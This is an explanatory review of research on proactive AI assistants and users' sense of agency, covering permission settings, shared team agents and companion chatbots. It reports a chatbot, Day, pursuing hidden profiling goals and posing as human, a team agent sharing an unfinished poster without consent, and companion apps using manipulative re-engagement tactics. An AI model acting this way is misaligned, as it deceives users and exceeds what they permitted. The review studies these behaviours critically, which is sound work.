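Participants were divided on ownership and authorship, the willingness to take public credit for a work. Half felt strongly that the results were their own, and half did not. One person in the second group had been exploring without an idea in mind, and expected to feel more ownership after starting with one. Another had picked from the AI's options at every step and was unsure whether the result was what they had originally wanted. The researchers suggest that people may feel more ownership with tools like this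 when they have a goal than when they are exploring. If so, a person with a vague intent could gain a sense of agency from an AI's lead and still not feel that the outcome is theirs, which could matter much more for a novel than for a feed.

The ratings are weak evidence. Before participants answered the questionnaire, the researchers told them that the study was about the tool's effect on their sense of agency, which could produce the demand effects Moore warns about. Participants compared the tool with others from memory, and there was no control group. When they rated only the questions, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant no change in agency, the average was 3.66, a much smaller increase than the unanimous preference suggests.

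### Agency and self-threat at the same time

An AI that leads can increase a user's sense of agency, which is compatible with the finding that unrequested help can cause self-threat. Agency and self-threat are different experiences, and the same message could increase both. If an assistant tells the sales manager that nine of her slides are bar charts and suggests three ways to vary them, she may feel more in charge because she now knows what to change, but she may also be embarrassed that software had to point it out.

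RED-REC's users had little reason for embarrassment, because nobody's professional standing depends on their feed and they can blame the algorithm if it is repetitive. The comparison in Harari and Amir's presentation experiments was also different, because the workers who asked for help only had to imagine a request that the researchers had already worded, while some people with Xie and Qi's waiting chatbot couldn't think of a request.

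Xie and Qi did not measure self-threat, so some of their participants may have felt a little without reporting it. A description of someone's habits could also hurt in other settings. For example, a writer may not enjoy being told that they have rewritten their opening sentence eleven times, even if the assistant also offers three useful options.

### Separating the first move from the options

A two-by-two experiment could show whether RED-REC's users felt more agency because the AI went first or because it gave them options. All four versions would use the same language model and give the same description of the feed. They would differ only in who opens the panel and whether it contains options.

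| | Description and text box | Description, options and text box |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens the panel after 20 posts | Group A | Group B |
| The panel stays closed until the user opens it | Group C | Group D |

If having options raises people's sense of agency, it should be higher in the groups that get options (B and D), whoever opens the panel. If the assistant's first move raises it, it should be higher in the groups where the assistant opens the panel (A and B). Leading might also help only when it gives people something to choose from, in which case agency would differ more between B and D than between A and C. A fifth group with an empty text box and no description would show how much the description contributes.

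The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Half a point out of 7 seems reasonable, since small experiments such as Xie and Qi's often exaggerate effects. The standard deviation of their agency ratings was about 1.06. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.06² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 36 people

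That makes 144 people across the four groups, which would be enough to measure the overall effects of the first move and of the options, because each comparison uses all of them. Testing whether the first move's effect is half a point larger with options than without would take four times as many people, or 576. With that many, the confidence interval for the first move's effect on perceived control would extend about 0.16 points either way, compared with nearly 0.8 in the original experiment. The researchers could then say with some confidence whether leading reduces perceived control.

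Researchers should show all participants where the panel is beforehand, so that failing to notice the icon isn't mistaken for reluctance to start. They should keep participants who still never open it in the analysis, because failing to start is one effect of an assistant that waits for the user to speak first. They should also collect separate ratings of understanding, influence, responsibility for the outcome, and self-threat.

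The researchers could also ask people at the start how clearly they know what they want to see. If an assistant that leads helps because people have only a vague idea of what they want, groups A and B should have their biggest advantage among the people with the least clear idea. The advantage should shrink or even reverse among people who came with a request in mind, as it may have done for people answering email.

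## Do permissions and settings keep users in control?

The companies behind the new assistants propose a compromise in which the assistant may speak first, but only within limits the user sets. The sales manager might let hers read her slides and point out old figures, but not change anything or open her email. She would get help she hadn't thought to request and still make the decisions herself. This works only if the settings let her specify what she wants and the software follows them. In an office, it also matters who chooses the settings.

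### Separate limits for watching and speaking

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, present SpotMe, an assistant with separate controls for what it may perceive and how far it may take part. They first ran a Wizard-of-Oz study in which 14 people explored a public website about fatal use of force by US police. A researcher posing as an AI watched their screens, listened to them think aloud and sent them messages. The researcher offered or gave unrequested help 70 times, and people took it up 38 times. In the other 32 cases, the researcher often chose a useful kind of help but sent it at a bad moment or gave it when they should have asked first.

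SpotMe, the resulting software, tracks the user's screen, speech, mouse and keyboard. Every 15 seconds, it analyzes the last 30 seconds and weighs benefits against drawbacks, much as Horvitz proposed. It then stays silent, asks whether the user wants help, or helps directly. Direct help is only a message, which might, for example, tell someone who has just said "70%" that the chart shows 35%.

Users can switch off any of the three sources of information, limit how much SpotMe may do unasked, and rule out particular kinds of help. The software filters out data from switched-off sources before the language model receives any input, then checks the model's decision against the user's limits. Enforcing these settings therefore doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

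Another screen, the Audit, lists SpotMe's interventions and some of its decisions to stay silent, with the reasons. In the main study, 16 people used SpotMe for a while before they saw the Audit. Three of them had thought its silence was a delay or that it was waiting for a question. One had wondered, "why is it taking so long?" After seeing the Audit, they understood that it had been deciding all along whether to speak. All 16 agreed that seeing these decisions helped them understand how SpotMe worked.

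Understanding a decision didn't always make people agree with it. Five people objected to a decision or to part of the reasoning. One wanted to tell SpotMe "Don't stay silent next time", but the Audit had no way to do this. Five people could see what data SpotMe had used but not how it had reached conclusions, such as that they were confused.

At the end, participants chose the settings they would want on their own computers:

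| The most SpotMe may do unasked | People | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Help directly | 7 | They wanted help with unfamiliar data, or found it tedious to answer a question each time |
| Ask whether they want help | 4 | They wanted to finish their own thinking first |
| Stay silent | 2 | They preferred to request help themselves |
| It depends | 3 | Two wanted direct help with unfamiliar material, and questions once they knew it better |

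Those who allowed direct help didn't want it constantly, and one would have set SpotMe to ask first if it kept "pinging me over and over again". One of the two who chose silence still wanted SpotMe to speak up if she was completely misreading the data. The settings didn't allow for that exception, although Maes's argument for speaking first is most convincing there.

Nine people left all three of SpotMe's sources of information on, and four of them limited it to asking or staying silent. These four wanted a quiet assistant that would already know the context when they asked for help. With a single setting for how proactive the assistant is, they would have had to choose between one that talked more than they wanted and one that lacked context. But the participants were using a researcher's computer to look at public data, so SpotMe had little access to private material. One of the nine said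 she would want it to filter out a personal conversation if her husband came in.

The starting settings may also have influenced the results. Everyone began with all sources on and direct help allowed, and five people ended with the same combination. They may have liked it, or they may have had no strong reason to change it after 90 minutes. Khan and colleagues asked in a questionnaire whether people had felt in control of how SpotMe took part, but they don't report the answers. The study therefore shows what limits people choose, but not whether the limits make them feel more in control.

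Settings can also create work. One participant highlighted text on purpose because he knew SpotMe looked for his clicks. Another expected that, with the microphone off, she would have to click and scroll more deliberately so that SpotMe could follow her, and she found the idea tiring.

### Asking before changing something

In 2024, researchers funded by Samsung Electronics published a Wizard-of-Oz study of how a voice assistant at home can speak first and still respect its user's agency. Six people each spent about two and a half hours in a studio flat, cooking, watching television or playing the guitar as they might at home. Six design students, one for each user, watched through cameras from a control room and played the assistant. They typed remarks that a smart speaker read aloud, and could operate the lights, blinds, television and music.

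The students spoke up about 30 times per user, or once every five minutes, and no user reported being annoyed. They always asked before operating a device, and users wanted them to, even when the answer seemed obvious. When one man played the guitar over background music, the assistant offered to turn the music down. He said the offer was "exactly what I wanted", but he would have objected if the assistant had lowered the volume without his permission. A woman who had just put on a film accepted an offer to turn off her music. She also wanted to be asked, because on rare occasions she might want both and would then have to turn the music back on.

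Users often turned down offers they liked. One woman, lying in bed with her phone, declined an offer to switch off the television but hoped the assistant would ask again another day. An assistant that treats every refusal as dislike would stop making offers that its user may want later. The researchers also recommend that an assistant helping with a choice, such as what to watch, keep adjusting its suggestions until the user tells it to stop. That advice may not suit other settings. The developers who used ProAIDE dismissed most offers that came just after they had rejected an edit, and an offer every five minutes could become unbearable within a week.

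The evidence on permission is also limited. The students may have always asked permission because the researchers had told them to adapt to the user's agency. Because they always asked, users only imagined what it would be like if the assistant acted by itself.

These users wanted to be asked every time, whereas some of SpotMe's users found that tedious. This is probably because SpotMe's direct help was a message that people could ignore, while turning down the music changes the room. Asking before making a mere remark can even be unwelcome, as it was in the experiment on food orders. So the sales manager's assistant might sensibly mention the old charts without asking, but ask before changing them.

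Sharing information about a user is harder to reverse than turning down music. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025), 200 people watched four videos in which a robot tells a human coach what it has inferred from a client's activity tracker and calendar, including that a "date night" may have involved intimacy. In two of the videos, the robot first asks the client what it may share. Imagining themselves as the client, viewers rated their control over the information at an average of 4.6 out of 7 when the robot asked and 2.8 when it didn't. Average trust was 4.6 when it asked and 4.0 when it didn't. The chance to refuse seems to have mattered to viewers even though the client in the videos always lets the robot share everything.

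Nearly all the viewers wanted the robot to ask in advance. Ninety-nine wanted it to ask only before the session, when they were alone with it, and 100 wanted it to ask both before and during. Only one person chose to be asked just during the session, when refusing in front of the coach could be awkward.

Nilgar and colleagues found no significant difference between a robot that volunteered information and one that waited for the coach to ask. But they tested only four of the eight possible combinations of features. The robot volunteered information in two of them, once with both a full explanation and a request for permission and once with neither, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of speaking first.

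### Settings that do nothing

If people feel better for having a choice they don't use, a company might be tempted to offer choices that don't work. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, even if the setting worked at random.

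Khan and colleagues cite this as evidence that controls can increase perceived control without changing what a system does. However, the original experiment's main result was about satisfaction, and a later experiment by a partly overlapping team found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that showed a random selection, and others had a different button or no setting. The fake slider in the original experiment had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, while the estimated effect of providing a setting in the new one was 0.13 points.

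Hsu and colleagues also found that using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that a person felt in control from 8% to 12%, and the working slider did no better. So a setting that does nothing may raise perceived control a little, but most people who used it still didn't feel in control. Only 64 of the 226 people with the fake slider chose to use it, and they may have differed from the others in ways the analysis didn't capture.

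Having a slider on the screen without using it made no detectable difference to how much control people felt. This is some evidence that a control doesn't reassure people just by being there, although a slider for tweets matters far less than a button that can stop an assistant from sending an email.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) gives another reason to doubt that choices with no effect easily fool people into feeling in control. Earlier research had suggested that people who pick their own lottery ticket feel more likely to win, even when every ticket has the same chance. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

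The tendency to blame oneself may be the bigger problem for proactive assistants, because many of their settings are hard to check. If the sales manager tells her assistant to contact her "only about important things" and trivial messages keep arriving, she may conclude that she worded the instruction badly. She also can't see the important messages it failed to send. She would soon notice, though, if it ignored an instruction to ask before changing a slide. Users can't see some failures at all. Hsu and colleagues mention a Facebook setting that was supposed to restrict people's data to their friends, but Facebook still passed the data to apps those friends used, which led to a $5 billion settlement.

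### When a whole team shares the assistant

SpotMe's users each chose their own settings. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, an assistant that colleagues had to share. Google developers built it, and over 20 teams at the company used it during a five-month trial. It had its own account in their group chats, documents and bug trackers, and could report bugs, schedule meetings, comment on documents and message people privately without being asked. Researchers who hadn't helped build it interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. They deliberately chose some who liked it and some who didn't, so the interviews can't show how common either opinion was.

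Participants praised some things the assistant did unasked. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were monopolising the conversation to move to a separate thread. It told one participant privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and the participant appreciated this. Another said it had found a bug by a route no human would have tried. One person called it a "lifesaver", and another wanted it to be less deferential and challenge people as a good project manager does. A team that limited such an assistant to answering questions would lose some of these benefits.

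The teams had many ways to limit what Team Agent could do. Each member signed a consent agreement before it joined. An administrator chose which folders and documents it could open by default, and members could restrict access to their own files. Anyone could add "#NoAgent" to a message or document to stop Team Agent from reading it. Teams could also set up an allow list so that Team Agent would start private conversations only with people who had agreed to them.

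Yet one participant who disliked the assistant's private messages couldn't remember "anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it". This person may have forgotten agreeing, or an administrator may have filled in the list without explaining it. Qadri and colleagues conclude that such safeguards depend on how administrators set them up and explain them. Another participant felt that the assistant had been "thrust upon us", and this affected how they saw everything it did unasked. People who felt they had a say in adopting it were more patient with its mistakes.

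The assistant could do the wrong thing even when its permissions were set correctly. One participant kept an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues that it was looking good. Team Agent, which had permission to open the file, promptly posted a link to it, although the participant hadn't agreed to show the poster to anyone. The developers had prevented a similar problem with private conversations by not letting the assistant use them in group chats. One participant found this too strict, because a human project manager can act on something said in confidence without repeating it.

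The assistant also affected how people talked to each other. Its private messages about people's tone made one participant feel a "need to be super positive all the time." Some participants moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats without the assistant, and one thought people might be using the team chat less. Someone who wants to avoid a shared assistant may have to leave the conversation, which isn't necessary with a personal assistant they can turn off.

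### Letting an assistant earn its freedom

Several participants thought Team Agent had started with too much freedom. One said a team gives a new junior colleague easy tasks first, and more power after they do those well. Another wanted to trust the assistant's answers before letting it act unasked. One team did roughly this, limiting the assistant to low-stakes tasks in an internal chat where they could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams set tight limits at first and loosen them as the assistant proves itself. They call this "earned" agency, meaning the assistant's freedom to act, not the user's sense of agency.

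A simple calculation shows how long this might take. In the earlier example, the threshold for updating the sales manager's charts without asking was 67%. Suppose the assistant first proposes updates and she checks each one. If it were right 67% of the time, it would get eight in a row right only about 4% of the time (0.67⁸), so eight good proposals in a row are fair evidence that it does better than that. For emails to investors, she might insist on 95%, and similar evidence would then require 59 good proposals in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. She might reasonably decide to keep approving those emails herself.

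The calculation also assumes that the proposals are similar, and success at one task may not predict success at another. One participant said that Team Agent did some things very well and others very badly, a combination people don't expect from a colleague. It could be great at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong". An assistant should therefore get more freedom only for the kinds of task it has done well, and the user needs a reliable way to take that freedom back. One participant said that when they told Team Agent to respond less, it agreed, but they had no idea where its memory had changed. Like the people with the fake slider, they couldn't easily tell whether their instruction had any effect.

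The recommendation is plausible but untested. It comes from interviews about an assistant that had wide freedom from the start, and the study did not include a version that started with less. A trial could give some teams the full assistant at once and others the same abilities in stages, then compare how many mistakes each group has to correct and how many people keep using the assistant.

### Whose permission counts

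When an assistant has only one user, the best-supported permission is a requirement that it ask before changing something or passing on personal information. The user can then let it comment as freely as they like. Separate limits on what it may read also seem useful if the software enforces them and the user can check what the assistant did. These controls work best when the person who sets a limit also notices when it is wrong and can change it.

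An administrator may allow the assistant to message staff in the evening and never find out that a sales manager dreads it. She may not know that the setting exists, or may not want to complain to someone who likes the tool. Each person should therefore decide whether the assistant may message them privately or share their unfinished work. The assistant's first private message could include the name of whoever enabled the messages and a button to refuse any more. Administrators can still sensibly choose defaults, such as which shared folders the assistant may open, if the defaults are cautious and people know how to change them.

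Individual permission isn't enough in a group chat, because an assistant can't be silent for one member and talkative for the rest. The group has to agree on how it behaves. A majority vote may be a fair way to decide whether it comments on a shared document, but not whether it privately criticizes somebody's tone. Team Agent's users hadn't settled who was in charge of it, and one compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. When an engineering lead told it to "stop talking" in a team channel, it sent the lead a private message asking to be given such feedback in private.

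## Is feeling in control the same as being in control?

An assistant whose actions are limited can still decide what to bring up. Suppose the sales manager's assistant asks before every change, as she instructed. On Wednesday morning it asks whether she wants to shorten her presentation, add more charts or make the tone more confident. She chooses charts, rejects the first design and approves the second. She has made three real decisions and may feel in charge, but she spent the morning on charts because the assistant raised them. Without its question, she might have phoned the finance director about the costs.

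The main objection to taking people's reports of agency at face value is that whoever speaks first picks the topic and usually the options. People who are comparing options may not think about what is missing. RED-REC's users, for example, could feel that they had taken charge of their feed without ever considering closing the app. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which examines whether people can revise a direction they gave an AI earlier, makes the related point that deciding whether to use something an AI has made doesn't by itself give a person control over what the AI does.

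People can also feel in control without knowing how their control works. *Control Without Control* (2026) describes two studies of assistive robots that responded to people's natural behaviour. Most of the participants who discussed control (11 of 15 in one study and 13 of 15 in the other) felt it when the robot seemed to respond to their actions and state of mind. One participant was sure they could stop the robot with their reactions, but couldn't fully explain how. They may have been right, but they would have felt the same if the robot had stopped for another reason. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, people who received help on a timer had less direct control over when it came, but reported no loss of agency.

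### Influence without the first move

An assistant that waits to be asked also influences what people do. If the sales manager asks for "a better presentation", a reactive assistant has to decide what "better" means, and she may never learn what else it could have meant. A feed that nobody adjusts still shows posts an algorithm picked. It is therefore unfair to judge an assistant that speaks first as if users would otherwise be free of influence.

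Fewer options don't necessarily mean less agency either, since people who could ask for anything may not ask at all. Defenders of assistants that lead can argue that what matters is whether people reach goals they would endorse after learning about the alternatives and having time to think. On this view, the question about charts harmed the sales manager only if she would rather have spent the morning on the costs.

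However, the assistant may influence what people endorse. Asking the RED-REC user who came to enjoy hiking posts wouldn't reveal whether they had discovered an interest they already had or acquired a new one. This hardly matters for hiking, since people often pick up interests from friends. It matters more when the company behind the assistant profits from the new interest, or when people come to believe something false.

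### A month with a chatbot that had its own goals

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) reports a study of a companion chatbot called Day that steered conversations in ways its users didn't know about. Over about a month, 22 adults talked to Day for a total of about 75 hours across roughly 192 sessions. They chose when to chat, and Day opened with a question, such as how their afternoon was going. They knew Day was an AI, although it was instructed to present itself as human. Before each session, without their knowledge, another AI model read their whole history with Day, updated a psychological profile of them and set goals for the conversation. One person's profile described deep-seated guilt, and one of Day's goals was to explore where it came from.

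Day also had two strategies. In one, it kept asking about the same topic even when the person tried to deflect. In the other, it switched topics at random and was instructed to "get bored". The researchers changed the strategy on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 people experienced both.

Both strategies could make people feel less in control. Persistent questions felt pushy. One woman said she had no time or space to organise the conversation, and another felt that she was only responding to Day, "who had more control". When Day changed the subject, people thought it was deliberately taking over. Half of them said, correctly, that it sometimes seemed to have its own agenda.

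Some people welcomed the steering. One woman said that ChatGPT just agreed with her when she vented, so she would "continue to spiral", whereas Day abruptly changed the subject, which shifted her train of thought. Twelve people acted on Day's suggestions, including a man who went to a bookstore with his girlfriend.

In the final interviews, the researchers showed people their profiles, Day's notes on how to talk to them, its memories and its goals. One woman concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", but thought seeing its plan would have helped her organise her replies. One man preferred not to know, because he would keep looking for the hooks. Another participant didn't care, and said nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one. Twelve people wanted to set their own limits, such as telling Day not to dig so deep when they were tired.

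The interviews also showed that some people had overestimated their influence on Day. Eleven reconsidered moments when it had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day noticed their reluctance to go deeper, but its strategy at the time was never to go deep. Three laughed at themselves for changing their own behaviour to try to influence it. These users resemble the people who felt in control of a fake slider, except that Day did respond to its users in other ways, such as by matching their tone.

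These accounts are direct evidence that people can feel an influence they don't have, but they come from a few people recalling particular moments. Yun and colleagues had no version of Day without hidden goals for comparison, so they can't tell how much the goals changed what people talked about. Most participants were in their twenties, and the researchers paid them to complete at least eight sessions. One said she had revealed more about herself than usual because she knew the research was about values. Yun and colleagues recommend letting users see an assistant's current strategy on request and adjust it, but they haven't yet tested this.

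### Whose judgement decides the outcome

An AI that speaks unasked could also encourage people to rely more on their own judgement. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people shortlist either charities to fund or films for a family evening. An AI proposed criteria for ranking the entries, and half the participants also saw a short, unrequested challenge to each criterion. After reading the challenge to "past performance", one person realised that new charities haven't had time to build a record.

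People who saw the challenges often reasoned aloud about problems like this, and mostly agreed that the challenges had helped them think critically. Their shortlists also varied more. On a scale from 0 (completely different lists) to 1 (identical lists), the median similarity between two people's charity lists was 0.30 with challenges and 0.47 without. For films, it was 0.55 with challenges and 0.77 without. The greater variety may mean that people used their own judgement more, since their lists would have been much alike if they had just accepted the AI's criteria. But each figure comes from only six people, and the differences were not statistically significant.

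The questionnaires suggest a possible drawback. People who saw challenges were less likely to say they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong (3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1). Drosos and colleagues suspect that some people relied on the challenges to do the checking for them, which would be a problem because an AI wrote the challenges too. However, only three of the 30 questions in the two questionnaires on reflective thinking showed a significant difference, and one or two would be expected by chance alone.

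Another approach is to test the assistants. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) sent 3,000 messages from simulated users to each of 25 language models. Other models graded the replies on six kinds of behaviour, including asking for missing information, correcting false beliefs and leaving major life decisions to the user. Support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. For example, a model lost marks if it steered a simulated user who cared more about palindromes than money back towards money.

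Models also lost marks for promising to check in with the user later, because they couldn't do so in 2025. Assistants can now, so an updated test would have to consider whether the user would want a check-in.

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026), models scored relatively low on measures of users' agency and thinking, particularly on not intruding on people's planning. Both benchmarks grade what a model writes, so neither measures whether people's decisions suffer.

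The closest evidence on real decisions comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

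Researchers found signs in about one conversation in 5,600 that someone had already acted against their own values. Typically, the person had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached, then regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs. Most people in the riskier conversations had actively asked Claude what to say or who was in the right. Starting the exchange therefore doesn't guarantee that people will act on their own values.

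In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when people had acted against their values, often with signs of regret, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, probably because they hadn't noticed. In the 1.5 million conversations, too, most people who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they would presumably have endorsed the outcome if asked.

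A thumbs-up shows approval, not a feeling of control, so these ratings don't directly measure the gap between felt and actual agency. Some people may also want to defer to an AI, and Sharma and colleagues don't consider that harmful in itself. But a company that judged its assistant by such ratings could easily reduce its users' agency without noticing.

### Messages that bring people back

A company may benefit from a message even if the user doesn't. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of how companion apps respond when people say goodbye, notes that these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, which all depend on continued use. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that five popular companion apps made substantial use of dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make.

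In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that ended every turn with another question. As one student was leaving for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. This is close to a re-engagement message, which is meant to bring a user back, although it came before he left. Because these companions were writing during a chat, the findings are only indirect evidence about notifications that arrive hours later. A notification may be easier to ignore than a question in the middle of a conversation, but it also reaches people who have decided to stop.

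A general assistant's useful messages are harder to tell from those meant to bring people back, because one message can help the user and prompt a visit. If a dot reports that the price of a television has dropped by $300, its user may save money and OpenAI gets another visit. Much depends on whether the company counts every opened message as a success.

Users may also misjudge who decided to send a message. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that can act by themselves, the developer's code often gives the model a chance to act, and the model then decides what to do. Users may think the companion decided by itself, although developers chose the triggers and default settings. When a companion holds back, users also can't tell from its behaviour whether the code prevents it from acting or the model is merely following an instruction.

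American state laws did little about such messages in 2026. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January, focuses on disclosure and safety measures such as referring suicidal users to crisis lines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Washington and Oregon passed laws in March that also address designs that maximise engagement (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*), but they don't take effect until 1 January 2027.

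The limits on engagement are mostly for minors. In Oregon, for example, a chatbot is not allowed to simulate emotional distress when a minor wants to end a conversation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Washington will prohibit manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, a ban that could cover some messages urging a lonely teenager to come back.

Oregon's legal definition of an AI companion, quoted in Mayer Brown (2026), includes asking "unprompted or unsolicited questions". But the system must also be designed to simulate a human-like relationship or companionship, so an assistant that only handles calendars and refunds probably falls outside the definition, however often it messages users first.

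### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies have published documents on how their models should behave; OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants to optimise for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It also lists respect for users' freedom among the Model Spec's subjects. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's summary of the February 2025 version, describes balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm.

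In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its general-purpose models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from pleasing users or naively following instructions. They want Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions" and to treat them as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. These two aims can conflict when an assistant speaks first. If the sales manager is still polishing charts at midnight, her deeper interest may be in fixing the costs section or going to bed. An assistant that mentions this once can satisfy both aims, but one that keeps raising it, as Day did, is no longer leaving the decision to her.

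Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They acknowledge that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, and they see a stronger case for rules where mistakes would have severe consequences. Their approach would let an assistant that takes the initiative use its judgement about most remarks, but might set a firm rule about spending money. Shneiderman would probably object to the unpredictable remarks too.

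These documents describe what the companies intend, but Askell and Carlsmith warn that training may not achieve it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies so that an assistant can learn to write the better ones. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but on 360 artificial prompts chosen to be difficult, it sometimes preferred replies that risked disempowering the user.

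### Tests that would reveal a gap

To measure actual agency, researchers have to find out what people want before the assistant can influence them. They could give a group of sales managers the same company figures and ask each to write down what her presentation should achieve and what she would regret leaving out. They would then assign each manager at random to an assistant that leads or one that waits. Afterwards the managers would rate their sense of agency. Judges who didn't know which assistant anyone had used would rate how well each presentation fitted its owner's goals, and how well it fitted the goals of another manager picked at random. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

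| | Sense of agency (1–7) | Fit with own goals (1–10) | Fit with another manager's goals (1–10) | Difference in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that waits | 4.1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Assistant that leads | 5.4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Here, the presentations suit their owners equally well with either assistant. But when the assistant leads, they suit other managers almost as well, so each manager's goals make little difference to the presentation. The managers whose assistant leads would have less agency than the others, even though they would feel more.

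People with a vague intent can't write down a goal in advance, so researchers would have to vary the options at random. Suppose half the users of a feed see a menu that includes hiking, and the other half see the same menu with cooking instead. If 50% of those who saw hiking ask for it, but only 5% of those who didn't, the menu raised demand for hiking by 45 percentage points. That could still be good for them if they only needed reminding. Two weeks later, the researchers could show everyone the option they had missed and let them switch. If many switch, the original menu had left out something they wanted. If hardly anyone in either group switches, people may be content with whatever they were shown, and their later endorsement is weak evidence that the assistant found what suited them best.

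With software, researchers can also replay a conversation, change something the user wrote and see whether the assistant acts differently. For example, they could replace a curt answer to Day with a long, eager one. If Day changed the subject just as often either way, the curt answer didn't influence whether it did so. Language models' responses vary, so researchers would have to run each version many times. Comparing the results with what users believed would show how often users were wrong about their influence.

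Researchers could also check whether users' corrections last from one session to the next, as *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) recommends. The paper found that chatbot users' satisfaction was 0.72 standard deviations higher than their feeling of control.

Some effects would appear only over months. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes testing whether repeated help leaves people more or less able to act without the assistant. Some declines might not matter. Sharma and colleagues argue that people who can no longer navigate by the stars aren't disempowered if they have GPS, because losing a skill disempowers someone only if they need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. The sales manager could probably forget how to format a chart without losing much, but forgetting how to notice that the costs leave out a failed warehouse would be more serious.
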